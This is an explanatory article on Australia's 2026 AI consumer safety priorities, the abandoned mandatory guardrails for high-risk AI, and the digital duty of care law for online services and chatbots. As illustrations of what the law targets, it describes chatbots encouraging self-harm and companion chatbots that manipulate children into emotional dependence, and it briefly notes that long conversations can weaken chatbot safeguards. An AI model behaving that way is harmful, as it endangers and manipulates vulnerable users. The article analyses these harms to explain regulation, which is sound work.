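# Australia's AI consumer safety priorities of July 2026

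## What did the Australian government announce on 20 July 2026?

On 20 July 2026, six Australian federal ministers issued a joint media release, *AI Consumer safety priorities*. It lists five areas in which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's government intends to protect people from harm involving artificial intelligence (AI): online services, personal data, work, shopping, and decisions by federal agencies. The government had promised such a list days earlier in the Prime Minister's *AI in Australia's interests*, and presented it as part of its AI strategy, the National AI Plan.

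The July statement is a short list of intentions, each with a minister's name against it. It has no legal force, because only Parliament, or someone acting under an Act of Parliament, can make federal law in Australia. It therefore created no new duties for companies or rights for consumers.

### The five priorities and who leads them

Anika Wells, the Minister for Communications, leads work on a digital duty of care, a legal duty on online services, including AI chatbots, to take steps to prevent serious harm to users. The ministers want AI companies to practise "safety by design", or building protections into a product from the start. The law firm Gadens contrasted this approach with the Online Safety Act 2021, which relies on complaints from users. Under a duty of care, a company would have to assess and reduce risks before anyone complained.

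Attorney-General Michelle Rowland is responsible for two of the priorities. One is a second round of changes to privacy law, after Parliament passed the first in late 2024. The ministers included privacy because they think AI-driven services need sound protection of personal data as much as conventional services do. The other is a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies, where a computer system makes all or a substantial part of a decision about a person.

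Amanda Rishworth, the Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations, leads on AI safety at work. She is to pursue it through the Artificial Intelligence Workplace and Employment Forum, a consultative body of government, employers and unions.

Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Treasury portfolio, is responsible for consumer protection. The ministers gave him surveillance pricing and agentic commerce as examples of risks to look at. Surveillance pricing means setting a price for an individual customer using data about them, such as a guess at how much they are willing to pay. Agentic commerce is buying and selling by AI agents, systems that act on a person's behalf with little human direction.

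The other two signatories, Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton, lead none of the five, although they hold the industry, science and technology portfolios. The government assigned the work to the ministers already responsible for the relevant laws.

The verbs in the list differ a good deal in strength.

| Priority | Lead minister | Verb | What the verb commits the government to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Wells | Legislate | Putting a law through Parliament |
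| Privacy | Rowland | Consult | Asking for views on changes to the law |
| AI safety at work | Rishworth | Pursue | Keeping the subject on the forum's agenda |
| Consumer protection | Leigh | Examine | Studying whether the law needs to change |
| Automated decisions by federal agencies | Rowland | Develop | Producing a framework of some kind |

The duty of care is the only one of the five entries that the government promises to "legislate". Leigh could do everything the statement requires of him by examining the options and deciding that existing consumer law is good enough. Rowland's privacy consultation aims to "strengthen, modernise and simplify" the law, but simpler rules could be either lighter or stricter. Her framework for federal agencies could turn out to be an Act of Parliament or a set of internal guidelines. The forum on AI at work cannot make law. None of the five entries, including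 the duty of care, has a deadline, a budget or a penalty attached.

The ministers described the list as "not exhaustive" and said it would "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts". They pointed to measures already in place or in progress, including criminal offences for sharing sexually explicit deepfakes of people without their consent, and work to ban "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images of real people. The five priorities in the July statement therefore built partly on existing work.

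### What "safety" covers

The release's heading refers to "consumer safety", while its text refers to "AI safety", which is a different thing. Researchers often use "AI safety" to mean the study of whether very capable systems will do what their developers intend, and whether they could cause a catastrophe if they do not. This work appears in the release only as background, in a paragraph on the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests the most capable models.

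The five priorities concern more everyday harm. A chatbot might encourage a distressed teenager to self-harm. A company might feed customers' personal details into a model for a purpose they never expected. Scheduling software might push warehouse staff to work at a dangerous pace, a shop might charge one customer more than another for the same item, and an agency's computer might wrongly stop somebody's payments. Some of these harms affect people as employees or benefit claimants, so "consumer" is too narrow a term. "AI safety" is too broad because it suggests that the list deals with the most dangerous systems, which it mostly does not.

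Charlton had explained this wide use of "safety" in a speech in Sydney two weeks before. According to a summary by the regulatory news service MLex, *AI safety not the brake on opportunity but the enabler* (2026), he said the government would pursue AI safety through every relevant agency and regulator. His examples were consumer law, workplace health and safety, online safety and the regulation of therapeutic goods, meaning medicines and medical devices. On this view, an unsafe AI product is a problem for whichever regulator already handles that kind of product. The five priorities do not include therapeutic goods, so the list is incomplete.

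### From announcement to law

A government policy must pass through several stages before it is legally binding. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Infosheet 7*, a public guide to lawmaking, Cabinet or the prime minister first considers the proposal. If they agree, the minister's department arranges for the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, the government's legal drafters, to write a bill. The bill, a proposed Act, has no legal force until it completes the process.

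Draft bills are normally confidential, but when the government wants outside comments, it can publish one as an exposure draft before introducing it into Parliament. Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Legislation Handbook*, a minister needs approval from Cabinet or the prime minister to do this. The minister must also disclose whether every measure in the draft has "policy authority", meaning that the government has formally agreed to it. In exceptional cases, a draft can be released without that agreement. An exposure draft is therefore usually a good sign of what the government wants, but the government can still change or drop it. The government released the privacy reforms as an exposure draft, which the law firm Thomsons describes in *A further stage of privacy reform*.

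Most government bills enter Parliament through the House of Representatives. At the first reading, the minister presents the bill with an explanatory memorandum, which sets out the bill's reasons and contents, and the clerk reads out its title. At the second reading, members debate the principle of the bill and vote on it. They can then go through the text clause by clause and amend it. The third reading is the final vote and usually a formality. The Senate, the upper house, also gives the bill three readings. Both houses must pass the same text, so any change the Senate makes goes back to the House for agreement. If the two cannot agree, the bill may go no further.

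The Governor-General, the King's representative in Australia, then signs the bill. This step is called Royal Assent, and it makes the bill an Act. PM&C's *Legislation Handbook* gives the usual wait for a signature as 8 to 10 working days.

An Act takes effect at its commencement, which may come after the day of assent. Parliament can set the date or let the government announce one later. If the Act has no commencement provision, it commences on the 28th day after assent. A company may therefore have no new obligations for some time after a law passes. The Act may also leave details to regulations and other instruments, which ministers or officials write afterwards and either house can usually veto.

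About 90 per cent of government bills pass, and most bills take two to three months to get through parliament, according to a fact sheet available from the APS Academy, which trains federal public servants. The Parliament of Australia gives a lower figure, about 77 per cent of the 458 bills in the previous parliament, but that total includes bills from members who are not ministers, few of which pass. The greater risk for the July priorities is therefore that a consultation or review never produces a bill.

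### Which laws are federal

Australia is a federation of six states and two main territories, each with its own parliament. The Constitution lets the federal Parliament legislate only on certain subjects. The federal government, which lawyers often call "the Commonwealth", has different powers for different priorities.

Online safety is the simplest case. The federal Parliament can legislate on telecommunications, and the Online Safety Act is a federal law, so the government needs only the approval of both houses to change it.

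The Privacy Act 1988 is also federal. It does not generally cover state or local government agencies, according to the privacy regulator's *State and territory privacy legislation* (OAIC). Most states have separate laws for their own agencies. Rowland's reforms therefore mostly do not cover a public hospital or city council that uses AI on people's records, although the Act does cover a private clinic. Her framework for automated decisions is narrower, covering only federal agencies.

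Consumer law works differently because the federal, state and territory governments manage it together. The Australian Consumer Law is a single national law covering misleading conduct, unfair contract terms, product safety and consumer guarantees. Under the Council of Australian Governments' *Intergovernmental Agreement for the Australian Consumer Law* (2019), the Commonwealth may not introduce a bill to amend it without the support of four other governments, including at least three states. The governments normally have three months to respond to a proposal, and the vote then needs at least 35 days' notice, so a bill usually cannot reach Parliament for more than four months. Leigh chairs the meetings of consumer ministers where much of this work happens, as a communiqué from the Treasury (2025) records, but he cannot decide the outcome alone. This may be partly why the ministers promised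 only to "examine options" here.

Work health and safety is the most divided area. The national body, Safe Work Australia, writes model laws, but they apply in a state or territory only if its parliament adopts them. Eight of the nine jurisdictions, counting the Commonwealth, have done so, some with variations, and Victoria has not, according to Safe Work Australia's *Model WHS Laws*. Later amendments don't apply automatically either, so each jurisdiction would still have to enact any new safety rule that the forum on AI at work agreed on.

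### The three regulators

Three federal regulators do much of the work of enforcing the laws on the July list.

The eSafety Commissioner enforces the Online Safety Act. The office began in 2015 with a focus on the cyberbullying of children and on child sexual abuse material, and its remit has since grown to cover adults and many more kinds of online service (eSafety Commissioner, *What we do*). The Commissioner can order services to remove cyberbullying and serious abuse, act against intimate images shared without consent, and demand information from companies. The Department of Finance's *eSafety Commissioner* also lists a system of industry codes and standards among the powers. Many of these powers deal with particular pieces of harmful material, and a duty of care would shift attention to how a company designs and runs its whole service.

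The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) enforces competition and consumer law, carries out market studies, and runs the National Anti-Scam Centre. It is the national regulator for the Australian Consumer Law. State and territory agencies enforce the same law within their borders and help to settle individual disputes, while a separate commission covers financial services. The Australian Government's *About Australian Consumer Law* describes this arrangement as "one-law, multiple regulators".

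The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) oversees the Privacy Act and freedom of information. People can complain to it about how a federal agency or a company has handled their personal information, meaning information about an identifiable person. It can also open an investigation without waiting for a complaint, or check how an organisation manages its data. In the private sector, the Act applies to organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million but to only some smaller ones, according to the OAIC's *What we do*. A small start-up with an AI product may therefore hold a great deal of personal data and still be exempt.

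None of these bodies focuses mainly on AI. The government later proposed a separate AI safety regulator, as iTnews reported in *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

### First reactions

Early coverage mostly repeated the list of priorities, and sometimes made them sound firmer than they were. MLex's same-day summary, *Australian government outlines AI consumer-safety priorities* (2026), included "new consumer protections", but the ministers had offered only to examine options. In the business press, Duke's *Federal government unveils AI safety priorities* reported that Rishworth would lead a program "to ensure AI safety in the workplace", although the plan was only to pursue the subject in a forum. Two weeks later, Gadens advised businesses with AI pricing tools or purchasing agents to prepare for potential new obligations under consumer law. That is sensible advice for a cautious client,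 but the government had not yet said that there would be new obligations.

In *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, the academic Henry Fraser (2026) welcomed the renewed energy but asked whether the plan was coherent.

The warmest response came from ACCAN, the peak body for communications consumers. In ACCAN's *Communications consumer peak body welcomes AI guardrails to harness benefits, manage risk* (2026), its chief executive, Carol Bennett, called the announcement "a genuinely significant moment for consumers" and backed broad principles because detailed rules tend to lag behind the technology. ACCAN had long campaigned for a digital duty of care and stronger data protection, so it had reason to welcome the announcement. But it had also argued for mandatory AI rules across the whole economy, which the government's list of priorities does not include. Bennett hoped that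 "real enforcement" would follow, by "regulators with teeth", whatever their portfolio. The ministers had offered little on enforcement. Their statement names a minister for every priority but does not mention the eSafety Commissioner, the ACCC or the OAIC.

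## Why did Australia build on existing laws instead of passing an AI act?

The July statement gave each priority to a minister who was already responsible for that area of law. In 2024, the same government had concluded that existing laws were inadequate, and it was working towards compulsory rules for high-risk AI across the whole economy, possibly in a single AI act. It dropped the idea in 2025. By then, a new minister who saw AI first as a source of economic growth had taken over, and the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had recommended adapting existing laws instead.

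### From consultation to proposed rules

The government began consulting on "safe and responsible AI" in 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It received more than 500 submissions, over a fifth of them from individuals, and published an interim response on 17 January 2024. According to the law firm Mallesons' summary, *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, the government concluded that existing laws did not adequately address the risks of AI and that it would regulate, because voluntary commitments were not enough. It had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws or try something else. Amending them would be a lot of work, because submissions identified at least ten legislative frameworks that might need changes, according to the lobbying firm Hawker Britton's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*.

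In September 2024, Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk AI and released a voluntary standard that businesses could start using the same day. In *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic said the standard would help close the gap between the around 80 per cent of businesses that believed they were doing the right thing on AI and the less than a third that followed best practice. He also wanted compulsory rules for high-risk uses, and said the public expected protection "if things go off the rails". He allowed four weeks for comments and declined to give details of fines or a starting date.

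### What the guardrails would have required

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) sets out duties for two groups. Developers are those who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications. Deployers are those who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. A bank that built its own loan-scoring system would be both, while its customers would have no new duties. Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have had to:

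1. publish an accountability process, including who in the organisation is responsible for what
2. identify risks and reduce them, starting before anyone uses the system
3. secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure that a person can oversee the system and step in
6. tell people when AI helps to make a decision about them, when they are dealing with an AI system, and when AI has generated content
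7. give people a way to challenge a decision or complain
8. share information about the system with other companies that build or use it
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. obtain an assessment that the system complies before putting it on the market, and repeat it from time to time.

The department preferred to define high-risk AI by general principles rather than a fixed list. An organisation would have had to consider how severe and widespread any harm might be to people's human rights, health, safety or legal position, to particular groups, or to society as a whole. Software that judges job applicants' suitability from their CVs would have been high-risk, but software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records, or facial recognition that unlocks a personal phone, probably would not.

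The department also proposed to cover all general-purpose models (those that people can use or adapt for many tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT). It reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model. The guardrails would have been very broad, applying to developers even if most customers used their models for harmless things. Organisations training the most advanced models with potentially dangerous capabilities would also have had to disclose that training to the government.

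The department offered three ways to put the guardrails into law.

| Option | Where the duties would be | Who would enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt existing laws | In each relevant law, amended separately | The existing regulator for each law |
| Framework act | In one new act, taking effect as other laws are amended to refer to it | The existing regulator for each law |
| AI act | In one new act that applies directly | An independent AI regulator, alongside existing ones |

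All three options would have made the guardrails compulsory, so a government could build on existing laws and still require companies to test high-risk systems, keep records and give people a way to complain. The later decision to rely on existing laws went further than the first option because the government no longer committed to writing the ten guardrails into those laws.

In November 2024, a Senate committee on AI backed the third option. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) made 13 recommendations, the first of which was dedicated legislation on high-risk AI across the whole economy. The committee wanted to define high risk by principles and add a list of examples that explicitly included general-purpose models. It also wanted the definition to cover AI that affects people's rights at work. But a Senate committee can only make recommendations, and the government did not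 reply until April 2026.

### The change of course in 2025

After Labor won the May 2025 election, Husic lost his place in the ministry. Information Age's *Tim Ayres named new industry minister* attributes his removal to "factional power plays" within the party, so his AI policy was not necessarily the reason. But responsibility for the guardrails passed to Ayres, who had different priorities.

Tim Ayres had been in the job for a few weeks when Sally Sara asked him what an AI act should do. He replied in *Interview with Sally Sara, Radio National Breakfast* that his "starting point" was the opportunity for economic growth. He accepted that the government would have to manage harms and might need to change some laws, but he gave equal emphasis to improving the skills of existing regulators. Asked whether he could guarantee legislation before the next election, he said only that the framework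 would take time to get right.

On 5 August 2025, the Productivity Commission published an interim report on data and digital technology. It advised the government to look for gaps in existing laws, fix them within those laws if possible, and pause the guardrails in the meantime. Two weeks later, Startup Daily (2025) wrote that the government was reportedly moving to abandon plans for an AI act and that Labor MPs were split on the issue.

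The government chose, for a while, to rely on existing laws in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. The plan aims to capture the economic opportunity of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. Its safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, makes existing laws "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and leaves each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. The main addition was the AI Safety Institute, which would test models, advise ministers and regulators, and collect reports from regulators about gaps in the law. The government promised to intervene if more regulation proved necessary, but did not say what would persuade it. Capital Brief's *AIs on the prize* calls the plan a "decisive shift" from the approach of Husic, who has since called openly for an AI act.

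In its response to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) grouped the call for an AI act with several other recommendations on safety and regulation, and did not explicitly accept or reject it. The government agreed that "a comprehensive regulatory approach is essential" and then listed the laws Australia already had, from privacy to workplace safety. It also confirmed A$29.8 million over four years for the AI Safety Institute, which "will not be a regulator".

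### The case for using existing laws

Much of the argument for dropping the guardrails was about cost. The Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) estimated that AI would probably add more than A$116 billion to economic activity over ten years. Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide, AI-specific rules could cause Australia to "fall behind the curve". However, the estimate covers the benefits of AI as a whole and does not measure how much of that money the guardrails would have cost. The Commission also acknowledged that the full effects of AI on productivity were still uncertain.

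In 2024, Husic's department had made the opposite economic argument, that low public trust was slowing the use of AI and sound rules would speed it up. Both effects are plausible. Rules cost money to follow, particularly for small companies, but a hospital or bank may be more willing to buy an AI system if the rules require testing.

Another concern was that a separate act would duplicate existing law. A company that sells an AI product already has to comply with consumer, privacy and discrimination law, and an AI act might require it to do similar things for two regulators. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had listed this among the drawbacks of an AI act, along with the time and money needed to set up a regulator. It also suggested that the act could not apply where another law already did the same job, as the law on medical devices might. That would reduce the overlap,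 but officials would have to work out the boundary between the act and each existing law.

Existing laws can also apply more widely than lawmakers expected. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In 2023 the eSafety Commissioner asked for changes to an industry code made under the Act so that it would cover generative AI in search engines. Since March 2024, without a new act of Parliament, the code has required search companies to take steps to stop AI-enabled search from returning child sexual abuse material.

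The Commission's draft recommendations, reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2025), supported AI-specific law only where existing frameworks could not be adapted well enough and a rule for all technologies was not feasible. The Commission wanted the guardrails paused until the government had finished reviewing the gaps. In its final report of 19 December 2025, it still advised using AI-specific law only as a "last resort" (Mallesons, *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*), but the government had already published its plan.

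The government chose to build on existing laws before all of the reviews were finished, so it did not yet know how large all the gaps were. The Treasury had completed its review of consumer law and found that the same protections applied to AI products as to other products. But AI was still under consideration in a review of the model work safety laws in April 2026, four months after the plan came out.

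### The case against

The best evidence against the decision came from the government. After two rounds of work, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported in September 2024 that consultations had shown the regulatory system was "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The department adopted this conclusion as its own and gave reasons that do not depend on how many people agreed. That matters because people who send submissions to a government inquiry are not a representative sample, and many want something from it.

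One reason was that many existing laws apply to the business that uses an AI system, not the company that built it. That business may be unable to check how the developer trained the model, let alone retrain it. Many laws also deal with harm only after it has happened, while a faulty AI system can affect thousands of people before anyone complains. Each regulator can also act only within its own powers. The therapeutic goods regulator can demand evidence of safety before a product goes on sale, but most others cannot, and government guidance will not give them that power.

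The department also doubted that reforming laws one by one would be quick or consistent. Each agency would have to find the gaps in its own laws, consult on them and compete for time in Parliament. Some regulators might give AI low priority because they lacked money or technical staff. The department expected this route to produce "regulatory siloes", in which some harms were not covered by any industry's rules and a company working in several industries faced different requirements in each. Adapting existing laws may therefore increase duplication for such a company, even if it reduces duplication for companies in a single industry.

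Outside the government, the Law Council of Australia agreed in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) that current law might not provide an adequate remedy for some AI harms. When the National AI Plan came out, Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney told reporters that it used "all the right language" but warned that Australians could remain exposed, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*.

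The objections do not prove that Australia needed an AI act. The department's first option, with strong central coordination, could have dealt with some of them. But by December 2025 the government had a new minister and new economic advice, while the law was mostly the same as in September 2024, and the government had not shown that the gaps had closed.

### One hiring tool under both approaches

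Suppose an employer buys software that reads CVs and rejects weak candidates, and the software marks women down. The department's paper mentions a CV-screening system that discriminated against women applying for jobs as software engineers.

In Australia, a job applicant rejected by software can complain about sex discrimination, as she could if a human manager had rejected her, but she first has to suspect that something went wrong. Privacy law will help her a little from 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must explain in their privacy policies what kinds of decisions they largely automate. She still won't learn why the software rejected her. The company that sold the software has no general duty to test it for bias first. To add one, the government would have to choose a law to put it in, and it may have to do the same again for software that marks exams or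 assesses loans.

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI software directly. It treats AI used in recruitment as high-risk, so the developer must examine its training data for bias, keep technical records and assess whether the system complies before selling it. The employer must tell the developer about risks it notices while using the system. Similar duties apply to high-risk AI in education, credit and policing. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the act. The EU is phasing in the act's duties.

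The European approach might catch the bias before any woman lost a job because of it. It also requires paperwork from developers whose software is fair, although the act exempts some narrow, low-risk tasks. The Australian approach spares them that paperwork but relies more on somebody discovering the harm. An AI act would not have replaced discrimination law in either place. Under Husic's proposal, the applicant would have kept her existing rights, and the employer would also have had to tell her about the software and let her challenge the result.

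### The speech of 15 July 2026

Seven months after the National AI Plan, Albanese took charge of AI policy himself. Middleton (2026), in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time*, describes a Labor Party divided between those who wanted minimal regulation and legal exemptions to attract leading AI companies, and those who wanted to restrain the technology. State governments were competing for investment, technology companies complained that policy was incoherent, and Labor's national conference was approaching.

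In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, the Prime Minister described the government's response to AI until then as "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". He argued that AI now needed a coordinated approach, as civil aviation had in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s. He announced mandatory national standards for AI, mainly about data centres and the use of creative work to train models, and said the government aimed to introduce the legislation to Parliament early in 2027.

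He also created an Office of AI in his own department, effective that day. Its job is to coordinate the design of the standards and the AI work of ministers across the government. Ayres and Charlton work with it, and the other ministers keep their existing responsibilities. Albanese did not describe any power to investigate or fine companies, so the office is not the independent regulator that an AI act would have needed. In his accompanying media release, he promised consumer safety priorities, which led to the July statement.

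The law firm Baker McKenzie saw the announcement as a "significant shift" from the December plan and concluded that "purpose-built AI regulation" was again in prospect. Minister Ayres disagreed, calling it a "steady evolution" in *Interview on ABC AM with Melissa Clarke*.

Baker McKenzie's description fits data centres better. The government published expectations for data centre operators in March 2026 and has since proposed making them legal obligations. When another interviewer pointed out that Britain had set up an Office for AI in 2018, Ayres cited Australia's "mandatory legislative framework for data centres" to defend its claim to lead the world.

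The July priorities left the December position on harm to consumers and workers almost unchanged, but added an office to coordinate the work divided among ministers. When the ABC's presenter asked Ayres whether the standards would grow to cover the effects of AI on users, workplaces and schools, he said ministers were responsible for those questions in their own areas, as the National AI Plan had set out. Albanese had said in his speech that the government did not aim to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk". Neither revived the ten guardrails or proposed an act for high-risk uses of AI.

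On 20 August 2026, Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI. According to Baker McKenzie, the committee must review whether existing laws are adequate, among other subjects.

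## What does the digital duty of care require of AI services?

Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on 25 November 2026. The duty requires companies, including AI chatbot providers, to find and reduce serious risks to users in advance.

Work on the duty began well before the July statement. An independent review of the Online Safety Act had concluded that the law was not keeping pace with changes online, according to the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* (2026). The Australian Government responded in April 2026 and set out its plans in May in an issues paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026). Officials were already developing the bill when the ministers promised in July to "legislate".

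The Australian Government's exposure draft of 8 September, the *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), sets out the detailed design of the duty. Parliament later changed some of the draft but kept its core, so it is a guide to how the duty works but not to the exact wording of the law. According to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*, the law makes social media, gaming, app and AI chatbot providers responsible for protecting users from seriously harmful material and conduct, with extra obligations towards under-18s.

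The September draft delays the duty until 12 months after Royal Assent. On that timetable, companies would not have to comply until about December 2027.

### Which AI services the duty covers

The draft applies to almost every kind of online service, including social media, messaging, websites, apps, search engines, app stores, hosting companies and internet providers. A chatbot that people use through a website or app is probably a "designated internet service", the Online Safety Act's broad term for services that give people access to material over the internet. The eSafety Commissioner already applies this category to some generative AI.

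The draft also adds a category for services that let users generate material with AI and share it through another online service. An image generator with a "share" button clearly fits, but a companion chatbot, which acts as a friend or partner in private conversation, fits less clearly because its users may never share anything. If only the new category could cover companion chatbots, their makers could argue that the duty did not apply to them. The older category makes that argument much weaker, and the government plainly meant to include chatbots, since Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms* lists them among the services that the bill would cover.

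The duty falls on whoever provides a service or can control it from day to day. Many AI apps run on a model that another company built. The app maker is responsible for the app, but the model's developer may not be, unless it also has day-to-day control or its own supply of the model counts as an online service. The duty therefore only partly closes the gap that Husic's department identified in 2024, where laws do not cover the company behind the model. An app maker can change a chatbot's instructions, filter its replies and check users' ages, but it usually cannot change the model itself.

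The draft sets no minimum company size, but it allows the communications minister to exempt services that pose little risk or have few users in Australia. According to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026), Wells has said that low-risk small businesses, such as a café or bookkeeper with a website, will not have to comply. A small start-up with a companion chatbot would have trouble calling itself low-risk, but it might still qualify for an exemption under the draft if it had few users in Australia. Before granting an exemption, the minister would have to seek and consider the eSafety Commissioner's advice.

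### What companies must protect people from

The draft's central obligation is to ensure, "so far as is reasonably practicable, a safe online environment". What counts as safe depends on the user's age and, for younger teenagers, on the type of service.

| Who is protected | What the company must protect them from | Which services |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in Australia | Seriously harmful material and conduct | All covered services |
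| Under-18s | Also material and conduct harmful to children, and harm from design features | All covered services |
| Under-16s | Also certain habit-forming features, which must not operate for them at all | Social media only |

The list of seriously harmful material and conduct includes child sexual abuse, grooming, threats, terrorism, and encouragement of extreme violence, suicide, self-harm, crime or illicit drug use. Most of the list describes things that people do to each other online, but the draft's definition of harm also covers conduct that no user engaged in, so a company could not avoid the duty by arguing that its chatbot produced the harmful words. The draft's exception for lawful private communications between consenting adults does not seem to cover a chatbot's conversations with a user, because the chatbot is not an adult.

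Whether material is on the list depends mostly on whether it encourages something dangerous or gives instructions for it. The list clearly covers a chatbot that urges a distressed man to harm himself, but not one that talks about suicide to direct him to a crisis service. Drugs are a harder case, because advice on taking a drug more safely could look like instructions for taking it. The bill that reached the Senate had a category of "excluded material", which was not in the September draft's duty provisions. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses public health, harm reduction, public interest and religious material under that heading.

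Many common complaints about AI are not on the list. A chatbot does not breach the duty merely by inventing a court case or giving bad tax advice, and a biased hiring tool would not normally breach it either.

For children, the draft adds pornography, bullying, encouragement of eating disorders, dangerous stunts, content that glorifies crime, and anything else that could seriously harm a child. It also listed material encouraging "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality", but Parliament amended that definition before passing the bill. The minister can extend both lists by legislative instrument after seeking the Commissioner's advice, so the government would not need another Act to cover a new kind of AI harm.

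The rules on design features suit social media better than chatbots. The draft lists five features: recommendations based on a user's account, endless feeds, counts of views or followers, disappearing posts, and similar features that people can use only when logged in. A companion chatbot can hold a child's attention without any of them. It may remember the child's secrets, speak affectionately, or send a message after the child has been away. The draft's definition "includes" the five features but isn't limited to them, so the Commissioner could argue that it also covers these chatbot behaviours. But the outright rule for under-16s applies only to social media, and covers only the five listed features and any the minister adds.

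### What "reasonably practicable" means

The digital duty of care requires AI services to do what is reasonably practicable to prevent harm, a standard that Australian work safety law has long used for employers. The duty uses this standard because no company can guarantee that a chatbot will never produce a harmful reply. A language model writes new text for each user, and nobody can test every conversation in advance.

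Under the Australian Government's draft, a company must weigh how likely the harm is, how bad it could be, and how the risk could be removed or reduced. It must consider both what it knows and what it "ought reasonably to know". For example, if other companies have found that long conversations weaken a chatbot's safeguards, a competitor cannot justify ignoring the problem by saying it never tested for it.

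After that, the company may consider a safeguard's cost, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. That would be hard to show when the risk is a child's suicide. The draft does not specify whether "cost" includes lost business, which could matter a great deal for companion apps. A limit on late-night chats may take an engineer only a day to build, but cost the company much more in subscriptions if users lose interest.

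Detecting risk also raises privacy concerns, because people tell chatbots very private things. A company could detect more talk of self-harm if its staff read every conversation, but most users would find that intolerable. Software that looks for signs of danger and alerts a person only in serious cases is less intrusive, though it will miss some cases. The draft leaves companies to decide how to balance privacy against detection. The Senate committee's report has separate sections on privacy, cost and the clarity of the standard.

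### From risk assessment to review

The duty also has a fixed procedure. Under the September draft, a company must:

1. identify the foreseeable risks of its service, the content, features and systems that cause them, and the people they may affect
2. assess how likely and how severe each risk is
3. record what it has done or plans to do about each risk, how well it expects this to work, for how long, and why
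4. take effective measures
5. review those measures regularly.

The assessment must be in writing. The company has to repeat it at least once a year, keep it for six years, and give it to the eSafety Commissioner within 30 days of a request. The Commissioner can shorten the yearly interval and set benchmarks that companies must use. A company that skips the assessment breaches the duty even if nobody has come to harm.

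A company must also assess any change that could create new risks before making it. This may be the most demanding part of the procedure for AI companies because they change their products often. Replacing the model behind a companion app could alter how the app responds to a lonely or suicidal user, even if the app looks the same, so the app maker would need to test the new model first. That is difficult if the supplier updates the model with little notice, so app makers may start asking for notice in their contracts.

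The requirement to give reasons for expecting a measure to work could also be useful, because a company cannot just write that it has "robust safeguards". It might run several hundred simulated conversations with teenage characters, count the unsafe replies, add a filter and run them again, which would give the Commissioner results to check.

Companies assess themselves, which is the draft's weak point. It does not require them to hire an independent auditor, although Husic's guardrails would have required an assessment of compliance before a high-risk system went on the market. Nor does it expressly require a new company to finish its first assessment before launch, though the duty applies once the company is running a service. The public may not see the assessments, though the Commissioner can order classes of companies to publish information about them.

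### The amendment on emotional dependence

On 28 October 2026, the House of Representatives added a harm that the September draft had not named. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, proposed the amendment, and the government accepted it. The amendment covers chatbot content or behaviour that both imitates emotional closeness and "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it in place of human relationships", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which quotes the Guardian.

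The clause applies only to a service that both simulates intimacy and fosters dependence in place of other people. A chatbot that acts as a 15-year-old's girlfriend meets the first condition, but it is covered only if it also meets the second. A maths tutor that a student relies on every evening may foster a kind of dependence, but it is not covered because it does not simulate intimacy. Bot Mutiny rightly notes that the clause is narrower than the Guardian's headline about a ban on emotional intimacy.

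The amendment extends the definition of material and conduct from which services must protect children. The ordinary duty applies, so a company must do what is reasonably practicable to prevent such conduct. Children can still use chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. The clause does not protect adults, even those who become highly dependent on chatbots.

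Even without the amendment, a regulator could have used the draft's general category of anything that could seriously harm a child, but it would have had to show that emotional dependence was that serious. Now it has to show only that the chatbot behaved in the way the clause describes. This will still be hard in some cases. A boy might talk to a chatbot for two hours a day because he has no friends, or he might lose touch with friends because he talks to the chatbot. The words "encourages or fosters" refer to what the product does, which is easier to examine than a child's social life. If an app replies to "I'm going out with my friends" with a plea to stay, the clause could apply whether or not the child goes out.

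The evening before the vote, Albanese said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for members of parliament.

### What is known about children and AI companions

Surveys show that many teenagers have tried AI companions, but estimates vary with the question asked. The best-known figures come from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by the American charity Common Sense Media. The charity surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Seventy-two per cent had used an AI companion at least once, and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. About a third had used one for social interaction or relationships, and a similar share had discussed something serious with a companion instead of a person.

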